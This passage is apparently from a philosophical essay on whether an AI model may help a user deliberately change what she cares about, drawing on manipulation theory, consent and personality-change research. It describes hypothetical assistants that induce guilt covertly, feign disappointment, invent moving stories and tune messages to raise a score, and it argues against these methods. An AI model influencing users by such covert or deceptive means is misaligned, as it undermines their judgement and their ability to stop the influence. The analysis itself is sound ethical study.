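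The exception could be dangerous if Ana's request counts as arranging whatever follows, because it would then permit an assistant to do anything to her feelings. Ana asked for an outcome but did not choose the method, whereas Odysseus knew about the ropes, chose them and told the crew when to untie him. Someone who says "help me care about chickens" has not arranged for an assistant to bypass her judgement, just as a patient who says "help me sleep" has not arranged for a secret sedative in her tea. Whether hidden methods also count as manipulation is a separate question.

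Killmister objects that Mele's conditions classify too many attitudes as compelled. Parents teach small children to respect evidence and to consider other people's needs before the children can evaluate either lesson, and most adults could not now give up these attitudes. An adult may endorse them, but only by using habits of thought she acquired in the same way. Mele's theory would imply that the attitudes people need for self-government are compelled. The objection seems right about childhood, but it matters less for Ana because she is an adult with a working capacity to judge, which an assistant can either use or bypass.

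Other philosophers deny that history matters, at least for blame. In another of Mele's stories, manipulators turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that if she then maliciously hurts someone, the victim can reasonably blame her, because she bears him ill will, wherever it came from. This may well be correct, and the manipulators could still have wronged her. If an assistant made Ben callous and he then ignored a neighbour in trouble, the neighbour could resent him, and Ben would still have a complaint against the assistant.

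### Self-determination and the power to stop

Ammann's account comes closest to an assistant's situation. Her "value change problem" starts from three claims: human values can change, some ways of changing them are legitimate while others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government gets and holds its power. An elected government can be legitimate and still pass bad laws. Similarly, a change of values is legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are.

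Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel, much like Callard's music student, starts with only an inkling of its value and comes to love it after weeks of close listening. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so that taste can't be why only Elsa's change is troubling. Ammann argues that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time, while the cult wore down Elsa's ability to do so, even if she went to the first meetings freely.

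A third person, Finley, has no particular interest in jazz until a video platform starts recommending clips about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything either, and the platform chose the clips at least partly to make money. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

If Ana visits the hen sanctuary and discusses it with an assistant when she feels like it, she resembles Daniel. She would be more like Finley if the assistant started bringing up chickens in conversations about her holiday and her tax return, even though she had asked for the change and Finley had not.

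Ammann's test concerns whether Daniel could have stopped the process during the weeks when his love of jazz was forming. He doesn't also need to be able to undo the result. He can't decide to find jazz boring again, and nobody thinks this makes his love of it illegitimate.

One reader objected that a change could fail Ammann's test and still seem acceptable. The reader's example was a change that a person endorses now, and that a wiser and better-informed version of her would also endorse, but that she can't interrupt once it has begun, like crossing a rope bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. Ammann grants that the example is somewhat persuasive. She replies that there may be no single wiser self to consult, since a person could become wiser in several directions, and that nobody knows what this self would say anyway. She also accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid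 good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, but she thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse.

The reader seems to be right about some choices. People have children and take religious vows, and we don't call the resulting changes illegitimate just because they couldn't turn back halfway through. These cases call for more care beforehand. But it is rarely dangerous to stop a conversation halfway. Ana can close the window in the middle of a sentence, so an assistant that made its help hard to interrupt would need a very unusual justification.

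Ammann's reply doesn't address the possibility that the process will change the standards a person uses to decide whether to stop. For example, after a year in the cult, Elsa would stay even if she were free to leave. Ammann calls her account provisional and says she hasn't yet tested it on parenting and education, where adults shape children who can't direct the process themselves.

### "Keep pushing me even if I object"

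Ana might expect to become discouraged and try to prevent it. Suppose she tells the assistant in June to keep sending her material about chickens until Christmas, even if she asks it to stop, and then in September she asks it to stop.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a version with higher stakes. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as "only his corrupted later self". The question is whether he can release her from the promise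 when, in middle age, he asks her to consent.

Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always cancel a promise that someone made to him, whatever he said earlier. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions are cases where something clouds the person's judgement. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes can refuse when you beg for one, because your craving is affecting your judgement. Odysseus's crew could ignore him for a similar reason.

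The middle-aged Russian is not under the influence of a craving or the Sirens' song. According to Parfit, his wife can think she is still bound by her promise only if she believes that, in some sense, she made it to somebody else, the young man she loved, who has gone. Parfit thinks this way of speaking can be reasonable. He holds that a person's survival over time consists in connections such as memory, intention and character, which come in degrees, and that when they weaken enough we may talk of an earlier and a later self.

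Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the two selves are separate enough that the older man can't release her, they are also separate enough that the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land. Parfit himself doubts that anyone can bind a later self by a promise. The wife is twenty years older too, so her own promise and her marriage vows may also have weakened. Beck also points out that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and that she made her promise to the whole man, including his socialism. He therefore keeps some right to release her.

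Beck's objections are even stronger in Ana's case. Only three months have passed, and the Ana who wants to stop shares nearly everything with the Ana who began, so it would be absurd for an assistant to tell her that she is an impostor. The Russian was also giving away land, and his wife can keep her promise by declining to sign a paper. The assistant could follow Ana's earlier instruction only by continuing to influence her mind after she has told it to stop.

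Parfit's argument about future selves, if anything, counts against the June instruction, though it might seem to support it. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and need protection, and concludes that it is wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to another person. In June, the future self was the Ana of September, so if she needs protection from anyone, it is from the Ana of June, who tried to silence her in advance.

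So the later refusal should win whenever the person understands what she is refusing and nothing temporary is clouding her judgement. Stopping by mistake is also safer than continuing by mistake, since Ana can start again in October if she regrets stopping, while another month of pressure may be hard to reverse. An instruction to disregard every objection would also leave her no way to report that something had gone wrong, and Alice needed to be able to say that the experiment was a mistake.

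An advance instruction can still do some good. In June, Ana might ask the assistant to remind her once why she began if she wants to quit straight after an upsetting visit, and to ask her again the next day. This covers a moment when she expected her judgment to be clouded, ends by itself, and leaves the final decision to her. Ben could similarly ask for a single reminder of what he used to believe if he ever starts to say that strangers don't matter. If he reads it and still wants no more reminders, the assistant should stop sending them.

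The hardest case for this rule is someone like Elsa. Suppose that before her first meeting she told a friend to get her out if she ever joined the cult, whatever she said by then. Her later refusal is calm, and no craving or bad night explains it. But there is independent evidence that drugs and pressure produced it, and she foresaw this when she gave her friend the instruction. The friend can reasonably discount the refusal and keep calling, visiting and arguing. He must not drug her to restore her love of jazz, because that change would also be someone else's work.

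## When requested influence becomes manipulation

Three days after asking for help, Ana tells the assistant that she had chicken for lunch. It replies that this is surprising, because she had seemed such a kind person. She feels guilty all afternoon and orders lentils for dinner. The remark has moved her in the direction she asked for, but she doesn't know that the assistant said it to make her feel guilty. If a friend had done the same, many people would say he had manipulated her.

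Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person because of how it works on them. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. They disagree about which of the many influences in between are manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal message would if it could make people buy a drink without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this standard is too strict, because people who give in to nagging or guilt have usually thought about it. But if every non-rational influence counts, dressing up for a job interview is manipulative. Massimo Renzo's more recent version avoids both problems. He thinks a manipulator uses a person's reasoning and deliberately interferes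 with her efforts to respond to her reasons. It is still unclear which reasons matter. Ana has a self-interested reason to keep enjoying roast chicken and perhaps a moral reason to stop, and a method that helps her respond to one may distract her from the other.

A second account treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if a person dwells on something that hardly bears on her choice. Noggle applies the influencer's own standards, so someone who sincerely thinks another person ought to feel guilty isn't manipulating them by causing guilt. Other philosophers require the belief or emotion to be actually faulty.

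This dispute is especially awkward when the influence is on moral concern itself. Ana is trying to find out how much chickens matter, and whether her guilt about lunch is excessive depends on the answer. If they matter a great deal, her earlier calm was the inappropriate emotion.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out pressure. In an early account of manipulation in medicine, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. Noggle's 2025 theory covers such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. But if the patient is right that staying on good terms with his doctor is worth taking the drug, he has made no mistake, and the doctor has still treated him badly.

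In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, meaning that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. A chatbot that guides people's moral ratings without telling them would meet this definition.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that people often manipulate each other openly. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Janice may see what he is doing. A defender of the hidden-influence account could say that if she couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. That seems too simple,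 because most people who give in to a guilt trip could have resisted, and they still have a complaint. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would count as manipulative only if the buyer didn't notice.

On Klenk's own account, a person acts manipulatively if both of these are true:

1. They aim to make someone do, think or feel something by some method.
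2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care. They may even care whether there are good reasons for what they want someone to do. For example, a parent who knows that vegetables are good for a child may still get the child to eat them by pretending that the spoon is an aeroplane. Klenk suspects that this kind of influence is often permissible, so on his account an act can be manipulative without being wrong.

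The accounts differ on whether Mike manipulates Janice. He hides nothing, and Janice has thought about her decision. He also believes that she ought to feel guilty, so on Noggle's 1996 definition he hasn't manipulated her, but Klenk says he has. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case, and Barnhill suggests asking instead which feature of an influence bothers us and whether that feature is a real problem. Her approach is a sensible way to treat Ana's case too.

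### Feelings and arguments

Part of what Ana lacks is a feeling, so an assistant that tried to avoid manipulation by offering only arguments couldn't give her what she asked for.

Appeals to emotion aren't always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which seem acceptable even when smokers learn nothing new from them. The Golden Rule also works partly through feeling, since people apply it by imagining being treated the same way.

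Arguments can be manipulative. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines a woman who argues for abortion rights and deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead her listener to the wrong conclusion. Although she is sincere and every reason she gives may be sound, Breakey thinks she wrongs the listener, because the listener believes she is sharing everything relevant that she knows.

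Where a feeling comes from matters more. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and from society. Holt comes to value parenthood by paying close attention to the child. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because paying attention left Holt room to decide what to value. He contrasts Holt with people who become self-denying because their families punished them whenever they wanted something for themselves.

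Ana's feelings could likewise come from attending to chickens or from a penalty for not caring about them. If she watches a film of a hen trying to stand up, she may feel something because of the hen, but if the film has sad music, the music might move her just as much over pictures of an empty car park. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one. This suggests a rough test for an emotional method, which is whether it would work equally well for something that didn't matter.

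The test also applies to Ben. An assistant could show him pictures of famine until he stopped reacting. That might dull his response to any suffering, including his children's, and he would learn nothing from it about what he owes to strangers. If the assistant told him what his past donations had achieved, he might feel calmer for a good reason.

A method can pass this test and still mislead. A film of the worst farm in the country directs Ana's attention to real chickens but gives her a false idea of how most chickens live.

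### Manipulation without intentions

Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation requires an attempt and Klenk's requires an aim, but it is unclear whether an AI system can attempt or aim at anything. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that it needs one and software therefore can't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers take a middle position, that software manipulates in a looser sense.

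People seem able to manipulate others without consciously meaning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be the point of the gifts, though Joan never consciously intends it. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be conscious would have to say that Joan isn't manipulating her relatives.

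Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a definition of intent for AI that does not refer to consciousness. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An assistant that mentions Ana's kindness whenever she eats meat, because guilt has worked before, has intent in this sense, whereas one that makes her feel guilty once through clumsy wording does so by accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also uses "intent" without implying anything about a system's mind, and adds that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

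*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other possible sources of the missing intention: the designer, the product's purpose, the user, or foreseeable effects. The user is a poor choice here because Ana is also the target. She intends to change, so if her intention counted as the system's, every method would look like her own idea. Foreseeable effects are more useful, because a company that tells software to change people's feelings, and sets no limits on how, can foresee that some methods will mislead those people.

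Klenk's account needs the least adjustment, because the fault it identifies is an omission. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of an AI system's users who choose a campaign advertisement with pictures of foreign-looking people because they expect the pictures to work. Software can also choose messages for their effect, without checking whether they show people a reason. Whether we call the result manipulation or something similar mainly affects whom we blame, because Ana's judgement suffers just as much if nobody meant to damage it.

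### Does a request remove the wrong?

The assistant's developer might defend the remark about Ana's kindness as follows:

1. Manipulation wrongs people only because they have not authorised it.
2. Ana has authorised the assistant to influence her.
3. So the assistant does not wrong her by manipulating her.

In other settings, consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Surgery would be assault without the patient's permission. Audiences pay magicians to fool them, and nobody thinks the magicians wrong them. Philosophers who believe in a right over one's own mind often describe that right in terms of consent too. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* reports that the standard version is a right against significant interference without consent, and the clearest violations Douglas discusses in *Protecting Minds* are changes made to another person's brain without consent.

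But manipulation can be wrong for reasons other than a lack of permission. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) objects that it insults people's dignity and displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. On Noggle's later theory, manipulation is bad because the mistakes it causes are bad, and someone who asks for a mistake is still mistaken.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to say whatever will make her care, true or not, and it invents a story about a hen that mourned a companion for a year. The following week, partly because of the story, she decides how much to donate, argues with her sister about dinner and considers whether to continue reshaping her concern. Ana's permission didn't make the story true, and her sister never agreed to the deception. A magician's audience also agrees to be deceived, but they know that what they are seeing is a trick.

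The developer could reply that the assistant has harmed Ana without wronging her, like a tattooist who gives a customer the ugly tattoo he ordered. That may be right about a single lie she specifically asked for, but it is less convincing about a general permission to deceive, because the false beliefs will affect her decision whether to withdraw that permission.

The second premise is weaker still. Ana chose a goal, but Renzo argues that manipulating people toward their own goals still fails to respect their freedom to decide how to pursue them. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most of us would forgive him, but it would have been better if he had found another way. Unlike Ana, the woman hadn't asked for help, but neither she nor Ana chose the method.

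To choose a method, Ana has to understand it. Faden, Beauchamp and King's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) argues that informed consent doesn't require disclosure. A doctor who needs a familiar procedure could consent to it without being told anything. By this standard, a psychologist who asks an assistant to make her feel guilty may well have consented to what follows. But Ana hasn't consented to the same treatment just by clicking past a sentence about "emotional techniques".

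Some methods work only if the person doesn't notice them, and researchers who deceive their participants have the same problem. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (Wendler, 1996) proposes "second order consent", in which researchers tell people before they enrol that the study involves deception. Amy Davis, who writes about research ethics, compares this to trials in which participants know some of them will get a placebo. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* says deception is incompatible with informed consent, but argues that indirect consent can still let some participants choose autonomously. An assistant could therefore ask Ana whether it may use some methods without pointing them out.

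This is the best version of the developer's defence, but Ana's case fits the research model badly. Davis lists conditions for deceptive studies, including that the deception is necessary, that it hides no more than minimal risks, and that researchers tell participants the truth as early as they can. Ana could visit a sanctuary or watch an honest film, so deceiving her is hardly necessary. A lasting change in her values is also more than a minimal risk. At some point the assistant would have to tell her which stories it had invented. Her concern might then collapse, which would show that it had depended on her believing them. If it survived, the lies might have been a useful start, though honest stories might have worked as well.

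Ana must also be able to withdraw her consent. She can tell the assistant to stop sending films, but she can't tell it to stop making her feel guilty if she doesn't know it is doing so. Asking her to renew her consent may not help either. Pettigrew describes someone who agrees to risky surgery because everyone around them has always taught that only productive lives have value. He thinks this consent is less than fully effective, because the person had no access to other ways of thinking. If Ana hears only one side for three months and then agrees to three more, her agreement has a milder form of the same weakness.

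Breakey suggests a "sunlight test", in which a method fails if it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent. The political theorists Dowding and Oprea propose a similar "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. The remark about Ana's kindness would probably fail, because if the assistant had added that it was trying to make her feel guilty, she might have been more annoyed than guilty. Passing the test isn't enough to show that a method isn't manipulative, though, since Mike's guilt trip works even though he does it openly.

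Ana's request therefore makes some methods acceptable that would otherwise be wrong. These are methods that she roughly understands and can stop, and that don't depend on her believing something false or fearing a penalty.

### Five ways of helping Ana

The assistant could do any of the following:

1. **Film.** It offers her a film from inside a slaughterhouse, warns her that it is graphic, tells her how typical the place is, and waits for her to agree.
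2. **One-sided evidence.** It offers two weeks of the best evidence for caring about chickens and tells her that it will leave out the evidence against.
3. **Guilt.** With only her general request to go on, it makes the remark about her kindness and doesn't tell her why.
4. **Attachment.** Ana talks to the assistant every evening and has grown fond of it. It tells her that it will be disappointed if she eats chicken again.
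5. **Tuned messages.** It sends her messages of different kinds, has her fill in the Moral Expansiveness Scale each week, and automatically sends more of whatever raises her total.

In the table, "bypasses reason" has its strict sense, in which an influence skips deliberation altogether.

| Method | Bypasses reason? | Tricks her? | Hidden? | Indifferent to revealing reasons? | Does her request cover it? |
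|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | No | Not if it is typical | No | No | Yes |
| One-sided evidence | No | Not if she remembers what is missing | No | No | Yes, for a limited time |
| Guilt | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attachment | No | Yes, if it can't be disappointed | No | Yes | No |
| Tuned messages | Possibly | Depends on the message | Yes, unless it tells her | Yes | Not in this form |

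Little of this counts as manipulation under the strict bypassing account, which is a reason to think the account too strict. On Klenk's account, whether the assistant manipulated Ana depends on why it chose the film. If it picked the film to show her how chickens die, it was trying to reveal a reason. If it picked the most upsetting film it could find, without regard to what she would learn, it acted manipulatively, even if the film was the same. Ana can't tell the difference from the film alone, so the assistant should tell her why it chose that one.

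The announcement makes the one-sided evidence acceptable, because Breakey's definition of rational manipulation applies only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Jurors know that the rules of a trial keep some information from them, so a lawyer who leaves it out isn't manipulating them in this way. But Ana still doesn't know what was left out or how strong it is, so the assistant should give her the other side before she decides whether to continue.

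According to the encyclopedia, making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative, so a person who is certain that eating chicken is seriously immoral may deny that the remark tricks Ana. The remark is still objectionable because she had no chance to refuse it and because it appeals to her self-image, which could have worked equally well to sell her a charity raffle ticket. The assistant could have asked whether she wanted to talk about lunch.

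An assistant that appeals to Ana's attachment resembles the doctor who lets his patient see that he will be upset. The appeal also isn't a good way to produce what Ana asked for, because if she gives up chicken to please the assistant, she is showing concern for the assistant and not for chickens. Callard's music student also relies on a friendship when she arranges to meet a friend at the concert, but she makes that arrangement herself, and the friend really will be waiting. Ana could similarly ask the assistant to check every Friday whether she has been to the sanctuary, which it could do without claiming to be hurt when she hasn't.

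The tuned messages are a problem because the software chooses them to raise Ana's total. If an accurate description of a hen's life raises it by one point and a misleading story raises it by two, the software will send more misleading stories. It may also send messages about trees instead of chickens if Ana is easier to move about trees, because concern for trees raises the total just as well.

A better version would track only the animals she asked about, tell her how it chooses messages, and use only messages that someone had checked for accuracy and relevance. It would still favour messages that worked, but only among those that gave her a real reason to care, so her score might rise more slowly.

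## What happens when people try to change their own values

Honest methods are of little use to Ana if people can't change what they care about by trying. Psychologists have tested this mostly on personality traits. Only a few of the studies deal with compassion, the trait closest to what Ana wants.

### How many people want to be more moral

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well the same question about them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait people already had. People generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they rated themselves worst, but this tendency was weaker for moral traits.

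Sun and Berman's *What's In It for Me?* (2025) examined why people are less interested in becoming more moral than in improving other traits, using four studies with 966 UK-based participants. It ruled out the explanation that people think moral traits are harder to change. Participants believed that they were already highly moral and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals, though they didn't expect becoming more moral to make them worse off. The first study's definition of morality included self-sacrifice, which the researchers removed from the next study in case it was putting people off. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* supports a similar conclusion, because once its analysis included how closely each trait was associated with well-being, nothing else about a trait predicted how much people wanted to change it.

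People can name moral improvements when asked. In two studies, Sun and colleagues asked 1,818 people to name one change that would make them morally better (PsyPost, 2023). The most common answer was to be more compassionate. In an interview with Washington University in St. Louis, Sun said that nearly half of respondents were most motivated to change for their own sake, and 16 per cent for the sake of their immediate family.

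A self-interested motive doesn't disqualify a request. Someone may start being kind to feel better and end up caring about her neighbours for their own sake. But an assistant shouldn't promise Ana that she will be happier. Most people who hope to benefit from compassion probably want to get on better with those around them, but concern for chickens might make Ana's dinners with her family worse.

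None of these studies included questions about the moral circle. One respondent wanted to "practice more kindness toward others in daily life", which could mean only people she meets. The number of people who want to care about chickens or distant strangers is therefore unknown, though it is probably small. An assistant could increase it. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, reports unpublished results in which feedback on people's personalities was the most effective way to get them to set moral goals. If an assistant told its users, unprompted, how their compassion compared with other people's, some might then make a request like Ana's, but the idea would have come from the assistant.

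### From wanting to changing

People who want more empathy tend to report more of it later. In *Moral Migration*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2020) asked people what they wanted to change about themselves, then measured their empathy and moral outlook every week for 15 weeks. Most wanted more empathic concern (feeling for someone in trouble), and even more wanted to get better at seeing things from another person's point of view. Those who wanted these qualities developed them faster than those who didn't.

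Their moral outlook also moved toward the pattern typical of liberals, who give priority to care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. *The unintended consequence of becoming an empathetic person* (Brooks, 2020), a university article about the 414 volunteers, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the volunteers may not have intended this. The study can't establish that growing empathy caused the shift, because the researchers didn't decide who would want more empathy. People whose politics were already changing may have wanted to be more empathic for that reason. Even so, an assistant should warn Ana, who has asked to change how she feels about chickens, that other views of hers may change too.

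People who want to change do so more effectively with a concrete plan. *Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments. In both, people who wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it over time, along with more of the everyday behaviour that goes with it. The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants extra help. In the first experiment, these participants set themselves weekly goals, which made no difference. Good Medicine, a blog, quotes the researchers' explanation that many of the goals were too vague, such as "talk to more people" or "stay organized". In the second experiment, the researchers taught participants to write if-then plans, which name a situation and what the person will do in it, and this did help them change.

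"Be kinder to animals" would be a vague goal for Ana. An if-then plan might be "If I pick up a pack of chicken, then I will spend ten seconds thinking about how the bird lived." She could also plan to put the pack back, but that would change her concern only indirectly, if at all.

Someone who plans to change their values would have to carry the plan out. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) tracked people for 15 weeks to test whether wanting to change was enough, and found that traits changed in people who completed the tasks they had set themselves. Some of them may have found the tasks easy because they were already changing, so the tasks may have caused less of the change than it appears.

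### A coach on the phone

PEACH, short for "personality coach", is a phone app that helps people change a trait of their choice, using a scripted chatbot that predates today's language models. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes how users take a personality test and then choose to raise or lower one of the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and negative emotionality (also called neuroticism). The app offers nine goals instead of ten because the researchers refused on ethical grounds to help anyone become more prone to negative emotions.

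For ten weeks the chatbot starts a conversation every morning and evening. Users mostly pick from ready-made replies, but each Sunday they write their own if-then plan. In the first week they tell up to three friends or relatives about their goal, and in the fourth they write down the advantages and disadvantages of changing. The app also tracks their progress and shows them short films, some explaining the benefits of reaching their goal.

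In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested the app on 1,523 adults. People who wanted more of a trait reported a rise of 0.52 standard deviations, and people who wanted less of one reported a fall of 0.58. Their friends, relatives and partners reported smaller changes, a rise of 0.35 and a fall of 0.22, and the fall was not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended. In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) mention a one-year follow-up that also found lasting change, although many participants had dropped out by then.

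The dropouts make the result hard to interpret. According to Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, only 36.2 per cent of those who took the first test also took the one at the end of the programme. Suppose the rise of 0.52 describes only the people who finished, and everyone else stayed the same. Then the average rise among all who started is

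0.362 × 0.52 = 0.19 standard deviations

which is small by convention. The people who left may have changed a little, or they may have left because nothing was happening. The waitlist group also waited for only four weeks, so the trial had no untreated group to compare with for most of the three months.

Olaru and colleagues also found that people rarely changed in every aspect of a trait. Those who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable (0.89 standard deviations) but hardly more assertive or energetic. Their friends reported no significant change in sociability but rated them as more assertive three months after the programme. If Ana chose compassion as her goal, her score might likewise rise only because she had become nicer to her colleagues.

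Few users chose a goal like Ana's. MindBlog's *Changing basic personality traits with a smartphone App?* (2021) quotes a passage from the trial reporting that 4.1 per cent wanted to become more agreeable and 6.4 per cent less agreeable, or roughly 62 and 97 people. About seven in ten of those who wanted to lower a trait chose negative emotionality. The trial is therefore some evidence that Ben could get help with his nightly dread, but almost none that he could stop believing he owes strangers anything. The researchers also excluded people who were in psychiatric treatment or whose answers suggested depression, so the results may not apply to Ben at all if he is depressed rather than just tired.

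A modern assistant can respond to whatever Ana writes, which PEACH could not do. Trials of language models have given mixed results so far, and they mostly concern health, work and habits. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being didn't improve. *Bloom* (2025) tested an exercise coach built on a language model. Users came to think more highly of exercise, but there was no immediate difference in how much they exercised. *Generative AI versus human conversational agent for reducing procrastination* (Hennemann, Fähnrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial in which neither the AI nor the human did better, and participants reported unwanted effects fairly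 often with both. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review, finds somewhat more favourable evidence for short-term changes in health behaviour than for other outcomes.

So Ana may well take an assistant's suggestions, as most people in the British trial did, but that doesn't mean they would make her care about chickens. *Bloom* suggests that she could also come to see caring about them more favorably without changing what she eats.

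### Two routes to a new value

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) reports three experiments, with 142 undergraduates, that tried to change a value directly. Some students spent half an hour on exercises about the importance of helping others, while the rest did exercises about how flexible personality is. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important, in both the United States and Israel. In Israel, they also became more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, the higher ratings lasted at least four weeks.

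The exercises combined three techniques. In self-persuasion, people come up with the arguments themselves. Consistency maintenance relies on people's wish for their values to match their actions and self-image. Priming uses a cue to bring a value to mind, often without the person noticing.

The result is encouraging, but the experiments were small. If the groups were equal, each had about 24 students, and effects detected in experiments that small tend to be overestimates. There is also no sign that the students had wanted to become more benevolent. Benevolence is also narrower than it sounds. In psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used classification of values, it means care for the people one is close to, while concern for everyone else and for nature belongs to a separate value, universalism. Ana could become more benevolent in this sense by being more patient with her sister.

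Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, explain how techniques for changing values might work. They think values can change by an automatic route or an effortful one. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind, and she starts to see situations in terms of it without deciding to. Their example is a woman from a collectivist culture who has just moved to an individualist country. When her flatmate invites her to a spa in the local language, his use of that language leads her to think of pleasure before cost. On the effortful route, something makes a person question a value, and after thinking about it she may decide that it matters more or less than she had supposed. People can resist effortful change because they know it is happening, whereas they hardly notice automatic change.

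Either kind of change usually fades, because people go back to their old ways of seeing things. Bardi and Goodwin think it lasts if the cue or the challenge keeps coming back. Occasionally one event is enough, if it makes someone think hard enough to connect the new value with many parts of her life. On this account, a single moving conversation with an assistant or a single visit to the sanctuary would probably have little lasting effect on Ana.

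Telling people what to value often makes them resist, but asking them to think about their own reasons can work well. Bardi and Goodwin describe experiments by Maio and Olson in which people's values changed when they tried to explain them. Most people had never thought about why they held these values, but those who already had good reasons for a value didn't change. An assistant could therefore ask Ana to write down why chickens might or might not matter before offering any arguments of its own.

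An older technique also changed people's values, but it is a bad model for an assistant. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank their values and then interpreted the ranking unflatteringly, for example as a sign of selfishness. They became dissatisfied with themselves and changed their values, and the size of the change didn't depend on whether they accepted the interpretation. The assistant's remark about Ana's kindness works much the same way and is open to the same objections. Arieli and colleagues point out that their exercises involve no fictitious feedback.

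An influence can work automatically without being hidden. If Ana hangs a photograph of a hen in her kitchen, it may affect her even on days when she doesn't notice it, but she knows why it is there and can take it down.

Ben's values may already be changing by the automatic route. Bardi and Goodwin expect people to give less importance to values they can't act on, so months of reading news he can do nothing about could weaken his concern for strangers, whether or not an assistant does anything. He would then be like Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. If Ben doesn't want that, doing one small thing for someone abroad might protect his concern better than reading more news would.

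### Real change or different answers

Kemmerly and Jayawickreme ran the study closest to Ana's request. After receiving feedback on their traits, 87 people chose to work on compassion and 92 on conscientiousness. For five weeks they followed if-then plans and reviewed their progress every three days. Both groups reported a short-term rise in the trait they had chosen.

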